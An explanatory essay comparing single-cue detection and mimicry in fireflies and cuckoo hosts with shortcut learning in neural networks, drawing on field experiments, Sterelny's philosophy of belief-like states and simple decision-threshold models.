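# Single-cue detection, mimicry and shortcut learning in animals and neural networks

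## Cues, mimics and shortcuts, with the firefly as example

Many animals start a behaviour when they detect one particular feature of their surroundings, and some predators and parasites live by producing that feature, which biologists study as mimicry. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition and chatbots, have a weakness that looks similar. In training, they often come to depend on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but not once the network is in use. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Philosophers are interested in the animal cases because, on one influential view, an animal that stops depending on a single cue has taken a step towards having beliefs.

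Fireflies of the genus *Photinus*, a group of American beetles, are a well-studied animal case. In the evening the males fly and flash while the females sit in the vegetation. When a female sees her own species' flash pattern, she flashes back after a delay typical of the species. The male moves towards her and flashes again, and after a few exchanges he lands and walks the rest of the way. *Mate recognition and choice in Photinus fireflies* (Lewis, Cratsley and Demary, 2004) reviews the experiments on this exchange. Females identify males of their species by the length, rate and number of the pulses, and males identify females by the delay before the answer. Colour seems to matter little. Smell seems to play no part before the two touch, since females in airtight containers and males without antennae carry on normal exchanges.

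Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat *Photinus* males, and they get them within reach by giving the answer.

### The hunters and their success

Naturalists had suspected this mimicry for some time before James Lloyd's *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965) reported the first direct observations. *Photinus* females are hard to find, so Lloyd, an entomologist, searched for them by walking around at night and imitating the males with a pocket flashlight. Five times, a *Photuris* answered. In Virginia, where he was imitating *Photinus ignitus*, the answer came after 5.5 seconds, the delay of an *ignitus* female. In Illinois, among *Photinus pyralis*, it came after 2.2 seconds, the *pyralis* delay. In Florida, he watched one female for half an hour as she answered twelve passing males of a species whose females flash about one second after the male's second pulse. All twelve turned at least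 part of the way towards her, and eight came within a metre before she stopped answering. The twelfth landed a few centimetres from her, and shortly afterwards Lloyd found her chewing on him.

The fifth encounter gives the best evidence of what the male responds to. Lloyd had been trying without success to attract males of another species with various flashlight signals. Then a *Photuris* female answered his light after five seconds with two long pulses. He copied her answer with the flashlight, and several of the males came to it, though not all. A flashlight has neither the shape nor the smell of a firefly, so the timed light was enough to attract those males.

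Lloyd ended the paper by asking how many such answers one female has, a question he took up again in a 1975 paper. In at least some species, a single female has more than one. She answers males of different prey species differently, and each answer resembles that of the male's own females. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) collects the few published figures on how often this mimicry succeeds. Lloyd followed *Photuris versicolor* females hunting males of four species and found capture rates of 4, 9, 20 and 54 percent, but did not explain why they varied. A female of another species answered twenty-five males before she caught one. In a Mexican pine and oak forest, Maquitico and colleagues observed *Photuris lugubris* females hunting *Photinus palaciosi* in 92 sessions, nine of which ended in a capture. Several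 males often came close in one session, so the risk to any single male was lower than nine in 92.

The males' behaviour seems to be part of the explanation. Maquitico and colleagues describe *Photinus* males that hovered less than a metre from the hunter for minutes, trading flashes without coming nearer. Those that landed walked towards her slowly. When she moved at them, they usually dropped several centimetres, and she did not follow. The same males approach females of their own species directly. This comparison rests on the team's general experience of *Photinus* courtship, not on a measured control, but if it holds, the males detect some difference between the two kinds of female before they reach them. The hunters press their lanterns against the leaf, perhaps to look smaller, and switch them off before attacking, which would help to hide such a difference.

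Two studies of spiders separate the flash from its usual sender in other ways. Males of the firefly *Abscondita terminalis* flash in trains of several pulses with two lanterns, and females give single pulses with one. In the data record for *Spiders manipulate and exploit bioluminescent signals of fireflies*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that an orb-weaving spider near Wuhan, *Araneus ventricosus*, gets the males it has caught to flash like females, which attracts more males. Smithsonian magazine's *These Spiders Use Captured Fireflies as Flashing Lures to Snare More Prey* describes how the team placed male fireflies on some of 161 webs, blacked out some of the lanterns with ink, and compared webs with and without a spider. Webs with both a spider and a visible lantern caught significantly more fireflies than the others. A trapped male with no spider present rarely lured other fireflies,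 according to the Cell Press release *Spider exploits firefly's flashing signals to lure more prey* (2024).

It is not known whether the spider causes the change in flashing. The team suspects the venom but has not tested it, and Dinesh Rao, who reviewed the paper for the journal, told Tomma (2024), in *Spiders may lure male fireflies to their death*, that this was the only point that had not fully convinced him. The doubt has little bearing on what the case shows about the receiving males, which approached a male of their own species when his pulses were those of a female. In Taiwan, ecologists at Tunghai University used LEDs that imitated a firefly's glow, hanging them in the webs of a different spider. *Spiders learn to trap glowing fireflies then use them as bait* reports that the lit webs caught three times as much prey as unlit webs, and ten times as many fireflies.

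### Detection, tracking and representation

A cue is a feature that an animal or a network can detect and use as evidence about something else. A *Photinus* male uses the delay before an answering flash as a cue that the flash comes from a female of his species. In mimicry, the mimic is the imitator, the model is what it imitates (here the *Photinus* female and her answer), and the receiver is the animal that responds to the imitation. Biologists call mimicry aggressive when, as here, the mimic signals a benefit to the receiver but harms it.

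A mimic has to copy only the parts of a signal that the receiver uses, as Maquitico and colleagues point out. A *Photuris* female can therefore succeed by copying the timing of a *Photinus* female's answer, even though she is much larger. In *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022) reason that selection will favour exact copies if males approach only a narrow range of answers. If males approach almost any answer, a hunter could use the one she gives her own males and would not need to mimic at all. They had not yet measured how selective the males hunted by *P. lugubris* are.

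The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the firefly as an example in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book about how belief-like states could have evolved from simpler ways of controlling behaviour. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises his scheme, which starts with detection systems, in which one specific cue triggers one specific response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its body register a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. Some ants carry a dead nestmate out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, a product of decay. Browne uses the ant example in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a review of Sterelny's book.

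Evolution can extend such a system on the input side or the output side. Changes on the input side produce robust tracking, in which the animal integrates several cues to register a state of the world, though that state may still lead to only one response. Sterelny's example is the reed warbler, which uses several cues to decide whether an egg in its nest is a cuckoo's. Changes on the output side produce response breadth, the capacity to respond in several ways to the same registered state. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau, 2004) discusses the vervet monkey, which may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert when it recognises a martial eagle, depending on the circumstances. The *Photuris* female's answers do not amount to response breadth, however many she has, because each goes with a different male pattern.

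A decoupled representation is an internal state that tracks the world without having the function of driving one particular behaviour. The standard contrast is with the states that make a frog snap at a fly, which never lead to anything except snapping. Spurrett takes Sterelny to mean that an animal has decoupled representation when it combines robust tracking with response breadth, while Papineau takes response breadth alone to be Sterelny's criterion. Sterelny calls decoupled representations "belief-like", at least in humans. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's scheme against the criticisms that its most complex system is as old as the nervous system and that its simplest one explains little of even basic behaviour.

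The male firefly only roughly fits the definition of a detection system. He approaches a correctly timed light, which is the part Sterelny needs, but he also appears to hesitate in front of the wrong female, drops when something comes at him, and may use touch or chemical cues on contact. Spurrett doubts whether any real organism is a pure detection system and treats the notion as a useful idealisation. The firefly is probably best seen as an approximation to it, with a long-range approach that depends heavily on one cue and close-range behaviour that depends on more.

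### When one cue is enough

Whether a single cue is enough depends on the environment, and Sterelny distinguishes three kinds. In a transparent environment, cues map simply and reliably onto what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, things that matter to the animal in the same way may look different, and it may be unable to tell them from things that matter differently. In a hostile environment, other organisms cause this confusion because they benefit from misleading the animal, as a camouflaged predator does.

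One species can live in more than one of these environments. *Photinus palaciosi* occurs at several places in central Mexico where nobody has found *Photuris*, and there, as far as anyone knows, a correctly timed answer comes from a *Photinus* female. In the forest that Maquitico and colleagues studied, the same answer may come from a predator. Where several *Photinus* species with similar delays share a meadow, the cue would be ambiguous but no animal would gain from the confusion, so the environment would be translucent without being hostile. The delays also vary with temperature, which makes the cue harder to interpret.

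In a transparent environment, the one-cue system can be the better design, mainly because it takes few resources to build and run, as Spurrett notes. Browne adds that such systems work well there with minimal resources but are brittle once other organisms pollute the information. They can also be fast. A cockroach that waited for a second sign of the toad would sometimes react too late. Fireflies also have little time. In most *Photinus* species, males fly for about an hour a night and can each mate at most once in that time, and a female's answers tend to attract several males.

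A second cue has another cost, which is easier to overlook. Lewis and colleagues describe mate recognition as a balance between accepting an unsuitable mate and rejecting a suitable one, and a stricter test reduces the first error by making more of the second. A simple inequality shows what the balance depends on. Suppose that a share *q* of the answers a male sees come from predators, that approaching a predator kills him with probability *a*, and that death costs him *L* in future matings. An additional check would catch a share *s* of the false answers. It would also turn down a share *m* of the true ones, each worth *B*, and it would cost *k* in time and energy every time he used it. The check pays only if

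*q · s · a · L > (1 − q) · m · B + k*

Where there are no predators, *q* is zero, so the left side is zero and the check brings a loss with no benefit. Where *Photuris* hunts, even a small *q* may be enough to justify the check, because *L* is large. (The prey risks its life while the predator risks only a meal, an asymmetry biologists call the life–dinner principle.) The low capture rates in the field come from males that were already hesitating and dropping, so they do not show that *a* is small for a careless male.

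The term *q* also matters for Sterelny's theory. He held that selection can favour a more error-prone mechanism over a less error-prone one as long as its errors do little harm. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* objects that this claim, in its fully general form, commits the base-rate fallacy, because what selection favours also depends on how often the occasion for each error arises.

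### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It receives the photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Layers of units then transform the list. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies one more step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

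The network's weights usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them using examples that people have already labeled correctly. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's scores are from the right label. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the network gets most of the examples right. Training tends to strengthen the use of any feature that helps lower the loss, whether that feature makes the label correct or merely occurs alongside it.

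Developers usually test a trained network on examples held back from the same collection. This exposes a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that depends on a peculiarity of the whole collection, because the held-back examples share it. That dependence becomes a problem under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use.

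Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that makes this exact. They divide the input into two parts, a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s*, and write *y* for the right answer. The division counts as one into core and spurious if two conditions hold. In training, *s* and *y* are dependent given *c*. In use, they are independent given *c*. In terms of probabilities:

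- in training, *P(y | c, s)* differs from *P(y | c)*;
- in use, *P(y | c, s)* equals *P(y | c)*.

The spurious feature *s* thus provides some information about the answer beyond what the core feature *c* provides in training, but none in use. Shortcut learning is training that leaves a network relying on *s*. Calling *c* "core" also assumes that the link between *c* and the answer holds in both settings, which the two conditions do not state.

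Suppose a network has to tell ripe fruit from unripe. Red skin is the core feature, and 80 percent of red fruit is ripe. The photographer happened to take most of the pictures of ripe fruit in the warm light of late afternoon. Half of the training pictures of red fruit have warm light, and 95 percent of those show ripe fruit, compared with 65 percent of those with cool light. Using the light as well as the skin lowers the network's loss, so training favors using both. In the packing hall, the light has nothing to do with ripeness, and 80 percent of red fruit is ripe under any lamp. The network is now too confident that red fruit is ripe under warm lamps and not confident enough under cool ones.

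The condition "given the core feature" matters because many harmless features correlate with the answer only through the core feature. Once a network uses the core feature fully, these add nothing to its predictions, so there is no reason for training to favour them.

Tanaka and colleagues also measured a shortcut in a task where they could change the inputs without changing the right answer. The task was to predict, from numerical descriptions of a problem, how likely one search algorithm was to beat another on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their sizes, so the researchers could stretch and squeeze the values of the test problems, keeping the order, without affecting how the algorithms behaved. A model that used all the available descriptions scored 0.85 on the original test problems (on R², a measure of predictive accuracy on which 1 is perfect) but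 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to descriptions that stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 on both. Since the algorithms' behaviour was identical, the first model's drop must come from its reliance on information that the algorithms don't use.

A diagram in the same paper shows a harsher case, in which the irrelevant feature's correlation with the answer reverses between training and test. A classifier that uses the feature gets every training point right and every test point wrong. Under the formal definition, the spurious feature only becomes uninformative in use. The reversal is relevant to mimicry because a mimic can turn a cue for a mate into a cue for danger.

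One question is how far the animal and machine cases are alike. Natural selection shaped the firefly's response and a predator gains from exploiting it, whereas nobody stood to gain when Tanaka and colleagues stretched their test problems. Another question is whether a system that moves from one cue to many becomes more of an agent, in one of the several disputed senses of that word, or only becomes harder to fool. Sterelny treats robust tracking as a step towards belief-like states, while engineers add sensors and training data to make their systems more reliable.

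## How reed warblers judge a cuckoo's egg

Sterelny's example of robust tracking is the reed warbler, a small brown bird of European reedbeds that sometimes has a common cuckoo's egg among its own. Cuckoos never build nests. The female visits a warbler's nest in the late afternoon, while the warbler is still laying its clutch, removes one egg, lays one of her own and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. According to Davies's review *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (1999), the young cuckoo hatches first and within hours, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The warblers lose the whole brood and spend about five weeks feeding the cuckoo, which they never reject once it has hatched.

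A warbler that removes the cuckoo's egg in time saves most of its clutch. Selection should favour warblers that do this, and then cuckoos whose eggs are hard to pick out. Each female cuckoo tends to use one host species, and Europe has at least fifteen types of cuckoo egg, which match the eggs of their usual hosts to varying degrees. The match is generally good where the host rejects strange eggs. Dunnocks do not reject them, and cuckoos that use dunnocks lay pale brown, densely spotted eggs among the host's plain turquoise ones. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds, reject few strange eggs. Davies takes this as evidence that each side evolved in response to the other.

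At Davies's study site, rejection by the warblers was probably a stronger influence on egg matching than competition between cuckoos. Cuckoos remove each other's eggs, and a well-matched egg is harder for a second cuckoo to find, which could instead explain the matching. But a second cuckoo visited only 14 percent of the parasitised nests there, while the warblers rejected non-matching eggs at 69 percent of nests.

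### The experiments at Wicken Fen

The 69 percent comes from experiments that Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke ran at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire and published in 1988. *The past, present and future of ‘cuckoos versus reed warblers’* credits this work with opening a new era of research on birds that lay in other birds' nests. Davies and Brooke imitated a cuckoo by putting artificial eggs into reed warbler nests, changing one part of the cuckoo's routine at a time.

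The warblers accepted 97 percent of the artificial eggs that looked like their own and 31 percent of those that did not. They accepted 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs, which may be poorer copies than the best artificial ones. The warblers may also have rejected some real eggs because they had seen the cuckoo.

The warblers also always rejected a matching egg if it appeared before they had started their own clutch. They were more likely to reject one that appeared at dawn, when they lay their own, than one in the afternoon, when they are more often away. When Davies and Brooke placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of matching eggs rose from 3 to 56 percent. Removing one of the warblers' eggs, as a cuckoo does, had no effect on rejection, so the warblers do not seem to notice an extra egg.

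Apart from the missing egg, these results closely fit the cuckoo's habits. She quickly lays a matching egg in the afternoon, after the host has begun to lay.

### Which features of an egg matter

A foreign egg may differ from the host's own in colour, spotting, size or shape, and an experiment can separate these cues only by varying one while holding the others fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection*, did this with the Oriental reed warbler, a related species whose nests cuckoos often use in eastern China. They added one artificial egg to each of 404 nests. Each was about the size of the warbler's own egg, 67 percent larger, or half as large. Some were plain pale blue, and the others were blue-green with dark brown spots to imitate the warbler's own.

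The researchers expected the warblers to reject the plain eggs more often, but the warblers rejected them less often. One possible reason is that birds see ultraviolet light, in which the plain eggs were closer to the real ones. Another is that these warblers know their own eggs' spots well enough to notice a poor imitation. In either case, a human judgement that two eggs "match" is a poor guide to what the bird sees, which is also a reason for some caution about the older experiments.

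The size of a foreign egg had little influence on whether the warblers recognised it, but it affected what they could do about it. They rejected large eggs less often than medium ones, though cameras at 76 nests showed that they pecked at large eggs about as often as at the others. An Oriental reed warbler has to pierce a foreign egg to get rid of it, and none of the 24 large eggs on film left the nest in the eight hours of recording. The warblers more often abandoned the whole clutch at nests with large eggs.

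Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, asked whether the bird compares a strange egg with the other eggs in the nest or with a memory of its own eggs. They placed budgerigar eggs, either plain or painted with black spots, and real eggs from other Oriental reed warblers in 104 nests. They added the eggs before the host had laid, after it laid its first egg (which they removed, leaving nothing for comparison), or among several host eggs. The warblers rejected the foreign eggs as follows.

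| Egg placed in the nest | Before laying | In place of the only egg | Among several eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain budgerigar egg | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
| Spotted budgerigar egg | 10 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 15 |
| Another warbler's egg | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These warblers did at least as well with none of their own eggs in view as with several, which suggests that they rely on a memory or an inborn template rather than comparing eggs within the nest. Davies's reed warblers rejected every egg that appeared before laying, but these warblers did not. The difference may be between the species, or between real eggs and artificial ones. Yan and colleagues give two possible explanations for the third row. The warblers may be unable to tell another female's egg from their own, or they may have doubts but keep the egg because rejecting one of their own by mistake would be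 a serious loss.

Several cues have little effect on rejection, at least in open nests. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, found that barn swallows were less likely to reject a white egg if it had dark red spots, but rejected round and oval eggs about equally often. Fulmer and Hauber (2022), in *A review of the cues used for rejecting foreign eggs*, reviewed 21 studies of the Eurasian blackbird. Five tested whether the number of eggs in the nest mattered, and none found an effect. Blackbirds did remove light artificial eggs far more often than heavy ones (75 against 20 percent), but this again probably reflects what a beak can lift. Size seems to matter more to some birds that breed in dark, domed nests, where colour is hard to see.

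The fullest evidence that a bird uses several features to judge an egg comes from Zambia, where the cuckoo finch lays in the nests of small warblers. One of its hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, lays eggs that differ greatly from female to female. In a 2010 study, Spottiswoode and Stevens measured the eggs as a bird would see them and tested which differences predicted rejection. The prinias used colour and several aspects of the pattern, including the size and distribution of the markings. According to the University of Cambridge, these were exactly the traits that differ most between prinia eggs and real cuckoo-finch eggs. The prinias seemed to ignore the fine scribbles found only on their own eggs, even though these would be an excellent cue.

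In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to four host species by swapping eggs between nests of the same species. In more than 150 trials with prinias, differences in colour and in how much of the shell the pattern covered both predicted rejection. In red-faced cisticolas, colour did not predict rejection, and the birds relied on how dark the markings were and on fine detail in the pattern. Each host has its own set of cues, although they all live in the same area and face the same species of parasite.

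### Does seeing the cuckoo help?

The 56 percent rejection rate after warblers saw a stuffed cuckoo is the best-known evidence that they combine an egg's appearance with other cues. It may overstate the effect in nature, because the stuffed bird often stays at the nest for five minutes in such experiments, whereas a real cuckoo usually leaves within seconds.

Štětková, Šulc and colleagues, in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, filmed great reed warblers, a larger relative of the reed warbler, in a part of the Czech Republic where cuckoos parasitised about three quarters of the nests. Seventy nests had a complete recording and a single cuckoo egg that the team could measure. The warblers rejected the egg at 6 of the 21 nests where they had not seen the cuckoo lay, and at 20 of the 49 where they had seen her at least once. After allowing for the egg's appearance, the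 team found that seeing the cuckoo did not significantly affect rejection. The egg's background colour affected rejection, but its spotting and volume did not.

The paper's title overstates this result. The estimated effect of a sighting ranged from cutting the odds of rejection by more than half to raising them more than fivefold, so a substantial effect remains possible. The two cues also give a bird different information. A sighting suggests that there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest but not which one it is, and a warbler that cannot find the odd egg can only abandon the clutch or guess.

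### Where to draw the line

Davies explains why a warbler might keep an egg that it can see is slightly unusual, using a calculation based on counts from reed warbler nests. An ordinary nest has four warbler eggs, and a parasitised nest has three warbler eggs and one cuckoo egg. A warbler that accepts every egg ends up with four of its own in an ordinary nest and none in a parasitised one.

A warbler that tries to reject a matching cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg about 30 percent of the time, and the cuckoo chick then destroys the rest. In the other 70 percent, it removes the right egg but breaks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5 of its own eggs. Its overall average is therefore 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg in the nest, the warbler still makes an error 30 percent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs with each error, so it keeps about 3.6 on average.

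A reed warbler that tries to reject an egg therefore gains 1.75 eggs if there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest and loses 0.4 if there is not. The gains and losses balance when cuckoos parasitise 19 percent of nests (17 percent using unrounded figures). The rate on Davies's sites was 22 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986, and 6 percent over Britain as a whole. In most years and places, a reed warbler with no other evidence does better to keep a well-matched egg.

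Hudson Reeve described this kind of trade-off in general terms in 1989, in a model of how animals recognise their own kind. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) applies the model to eggs. Here *d* is the difference between the oddest-looking egg in a nest and the host's template. It is usually small when that egg is the host's own and larger when it is a cuckoo's, but the two distributions overlap because some of the host's own eggs are odd and some cuckoo eggs are good copies.

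The host needs a cut-off somewhere on that line, with the same trade-off as in the firefly's choice of mates: a low one makes the host throw out more of its own eggs, and a high one makes it keep more cuckoo eggs. Write *w(d)* for the height of the host's own hump at *d*, *c(d)* for the height of the cuckoo's, and *p* for the chance, before the host looks, that there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest. If removing a cuckoo's egg gains *G* and a false alarm costs *C*, rejection pays when

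*c(d) / w(d) > (1 − p) · C / (p · G)*

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an egg this odd is if a cuckoo laid it than if the host did. It normally rises with *d*, so there is one best cut-off, where the two sides are equal. More parasitism lowers the right side and moves the cut-off towards smaller differences, which makes the host stricter. More harmful false alarms make the host more tolerant, and a greater gain from removing a cuckoo's egg makes it stricter.

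Field evidence supports the prediction about parasitism rates fairly well. *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that parasitism at Wicken Fen fell from 24 percent of nests in 1985 to 1 percent in 2012, and that egg rejection fell with it. Davies had already seen rejection of non-matching eggs drop from 75 to 25 percent of nests by the late 1990s. That was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds must be adjusting their behavior. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* compared sites instead of years. Rejection was lowest at two Welsh sites without cuckoos, higher at a site where cuckoos were nearby but not laying, and highest at Wicken Fen.

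Birds may look less carefully when there are few cuckoos, which could explain these changes without any shift in the cut-off. Work on the Daurian redstart, another cuckoo host, helps to separate the two explanations. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, treated pecking at a foreign egg as a sign that the bird had recognised it. Females that inspected the clutch more often were more likely to recognise the egg but no more likely to eject it. In earlier work that they cite, what redstarts did with an egg they had recognised depended on the risk of parasitism. All of them ejected it when the risk was high, but half kept it when there was no risk.

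There is also some evidence that hosts respond to the harm that can follow rejection. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that remove cuckoo eggs, and those magpies then accept more of them. The assumption that hosts respond to the size of the difference between an egg and their own is less secure. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes that reject browner eggs and tolerate bluer ones, even when the two are equally different from their own. A single measure of difference omits whether an egg is browner or bluer, which affects whether these thrushes reject it.

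### Adding up the evidence

A host could use the same inequality to combine cues of different kinds. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, and the host multiplies the odds of parasitism by each ratio in turn. The starting odds in this example are realistic, since IFLScience gives a natural parasitism rate of about 5 percent for Wicken Fen around 2013. The other numbers are invented.

If 5 percent of nests are parasitised, the odds that a given nest is parasitised are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose one egg looks slightly wrong, which happens in 50 percent of parasitised nests and 20 percent of others. The likelihood ratio is 50/20, or 2.5, so the odds become 2.5 to 19, a probability of about 12 percent. That is below Davies's break-even point of 19 percent, so the warbler should keep the egg.

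Now suppose the warbler also sees a cuckoo at the nest. Warblers see one at 30 percent of parasitised nests and at 10 percent of others, because cuckoos sometimes visit without laying. The sighting therefore triples the odds to 7.5 to 19, a probability of about 28 percent, and the warbler should reject. The sighting alone would have given odds of 3 to 19, or about 14 percent, which is too low to justify rejection, as is the probability from the first cue alone.

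Thorogood and Davies found something similar when they played recordings of warblers mobbing a cuckoo and showed some pairs a wooden cuckoo at their own nest. The neighbours' alarm was not enough to make a pair eject an egg, and the birds also needed signs of a cuckoo near their own nest. A warbler could behave in much the same way without doing arithmetic, if its readiness to reject rose with each cue and it acted above a certain level.

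Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent among parasitised nests and among unparasitised ones. Within each group, odd-looking eggs must be equally common whether or not the warblers saw a cuckoo. If they are more common where the warblers saw one, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice. If the second cue merely repeated the first, multiplying by 2.5 twice would raise the probability to about 25 percent and make the warbler reject the egg, although the evidence would support only 12 percent.

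The sight of the parasite and the appearance of an egg are plausibly close to independent cues. Colour and spotting could easily not be independent, since dim light in a nest affects both. Dixit and colleagues found only weak correlations among the egg traits that each of their four hosts used, which is some evidence of independence in the host's own eggs. These traits may be more strongly correlated in the parasite's eggs, because a lineage under pressure to match one host's colour is also under pressure to match its pattern.

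### How the cuckoo keeps up

A cue is useful to the host only while its likelihood ratio is well above 1, and a mimic can lower that ratio. If the cuckoo in the example laid an egg that looked no odder than the warbler's own, the egg's ratio would be 1, and even if the warbler saw a cuckoo, the probability that one had laid in the nest would be 14 percent. The cuckoo could also avoid being seen. Not seeing a cuckoo is slight evidence that none has laid (70/90, a ratio of about 0.8), and it would lower the warbler's estimate for the odd egg from 12 to 9 percent. The warbler keeps the egg as long as the product of the ratios stays below about 4.3, the level at which rejection becomes the better choice, so the cuckoo can succeed without making every cue uninformative.

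*Pattern mimicry of host eggs by the common cuckoo* (2010) shows that cuckoos copy the markings of host eggs as well as the colour. In the cuckoo finch, the adult is also harder for hosts to identify. According to *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, the female resembles the female southern red bishop, a harmless local weaver. Prinias have responded with what the paper calls generalised defences, so they also raise false alarms at the harmless bird.

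An egg that closely matches one host's eggs is likely to match another host's less well, and the 2010 study suggests that cuckoos may keep somewhat average markings in order to use secondary hosts. Even for a single host, an exact copy may not be the best egg. Herring gulls prefer an artificial egg that is slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Such an egg is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than the host's, though it is unknown whether warblers share the gulls' preference.

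*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* combines an experiment on American robins, in which earlier experience of foreign eggs changed the birds' later decisions, with a mathematical model of host and parasite evolving together. In the model, the more the hosts learn, the narrower the range of eggs they accept and the more closely the parasite's eggs come to match the hosts' own.

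Hosts can also defend themselves by laying eggs that are harder to copy. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes cuckoo finches that lay without regard to the type of egg in the nest and so lose many of their own. The zitting cisticola, one of the hosts that Dixit and colleagues studied, shows how these losses grow with the number of traits that vary. Its eggs are blue or white, with small speckles or large blotches, and the markings are pale or dark. These traits would allow eight combinations, but dark blotches do not occur, which leaves six. If all six were equally common, a cuckoo finch laying at random would match about one nest in six.

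These distinct types also ease the trade-off between the two errors. A female's own eggs nearly always belong to one type, so she can reject the other types with little risk of rejecting her own eggs. Zitting cisticolas made the fewest errors of both kinds among the four hosts. They rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in at least one of the three traits, and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched in all three.

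## Why the same warblers feed a cuckoo chick

Reed warblers can reject an egg that looks slightly wrong, but they usually feed whatever hatches from an egg they have kept. They feed a young cuckoo even though its mouth is much brighter and redder than a warbler chick's and it grows to six times their own weight. They also feed chicks of other species that experimenters put in the nest. Poor eyesight or memory is unlikely to be the reason, since the birds need both to judge eggs.

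### How one chick gets the food of a brood

A cuckoo chick that has thrown out the other eggs has no competitors, but it has to do all the begging. Parents normally bring less food to one chick than to several, yet reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo at about the same rate as an average brood of their own. Davies's review summarises experiments on this that he, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published in 1998.

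They first tested the cuckoo's size and found that size alone doesn't explain how much the warblers feed a cuckoo. When they replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo, the warblers fed it about as much as one warbler chick, which is less than they would feed a cuckoo.

The cuckoo's begging call was a better candidate. It is a very rapid "si-si-si-si" that sounds to humans like a whole brood of warblers. Each call resembles that of a single warbler chick, but the cuckoo produced 5.6 a second, compared with about 3.6 for a brood and about one for a blackbird or thrush. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the lone blackbird or thrush, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the warblers were not just responding to extra noise,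 the researchers also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of a brood or a cuckoo increased feeding there, but those of one warbler chick did not.

The warblers also respond to what they see, mainly the chicks' open mouths, or gapes. In 1999, Kilner, Noble and Davies examined how parents combine gape area with calling. In Davies's interpretation, the cuckoo makes up for having only one gape by calling faster. In *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* (1999), Kilner and Davies tested several explanations for the rapid call that focus on different links between the chick's need, its begging and the food it gets.

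A simple feeding rule shows how calls could replace gapes. Suppose parents bring food in proportion to *G + k·C*, where *G* is the number of gapes, *C* is the number of calls per second, and *k* is the number of gapes that one call per second is worth. A brood of four warblers scores 4 + 3.6*k*, and a cuckoo scores 1 + 5.6*k*. The scores are equal, at 9.4, when *k* is 1.5. With the same *k*, a thrush chick that calls once a second scores only 2.5. The real rule is probably not linear. A cuckoo's gape is also larger than a warbler's, and if it counted as two gapes, the scores would be equal when *k* is 1.

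Warbler chicks could also get more food by calling faster, but they have less to gain. A chick in a brood of four does all of its extra calling itself but gets only part of the extra food, while a cuckoo gets all of it. This may be why call rate remains a reasonable guide to a brood's needs in nests without a cuckoo. A honeyguide chick, an African parasite that kills the host's young, reportedly also sounds like several chicks.

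### How much food, and for whose chick

The parents therefore use at least two cues to decide how much food to bring, but apparently none to decide whether the chick is theirs. We learn little from counting an animal's cues unless we know what it uses them to judge. In Sterelny's terms, a reed warbler may robustly track how much food its nest needs and whether an egg is its own, but not track whether a chick is its own at all. Robust tracking is thus a relation between an animal and a particular state of the world, so the same bird can robustly track some states and not others.

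The second cue also protects the warbler less than one might expect. If the parents add the two cues together, a cuckoo can make up for a weak one by exaggerating the other. There is no sign that reed warblers compare the cues, although a parent that did could notice that it was hearing a brood but seeing only one mouth, which would be good evidence of a cuckoo.

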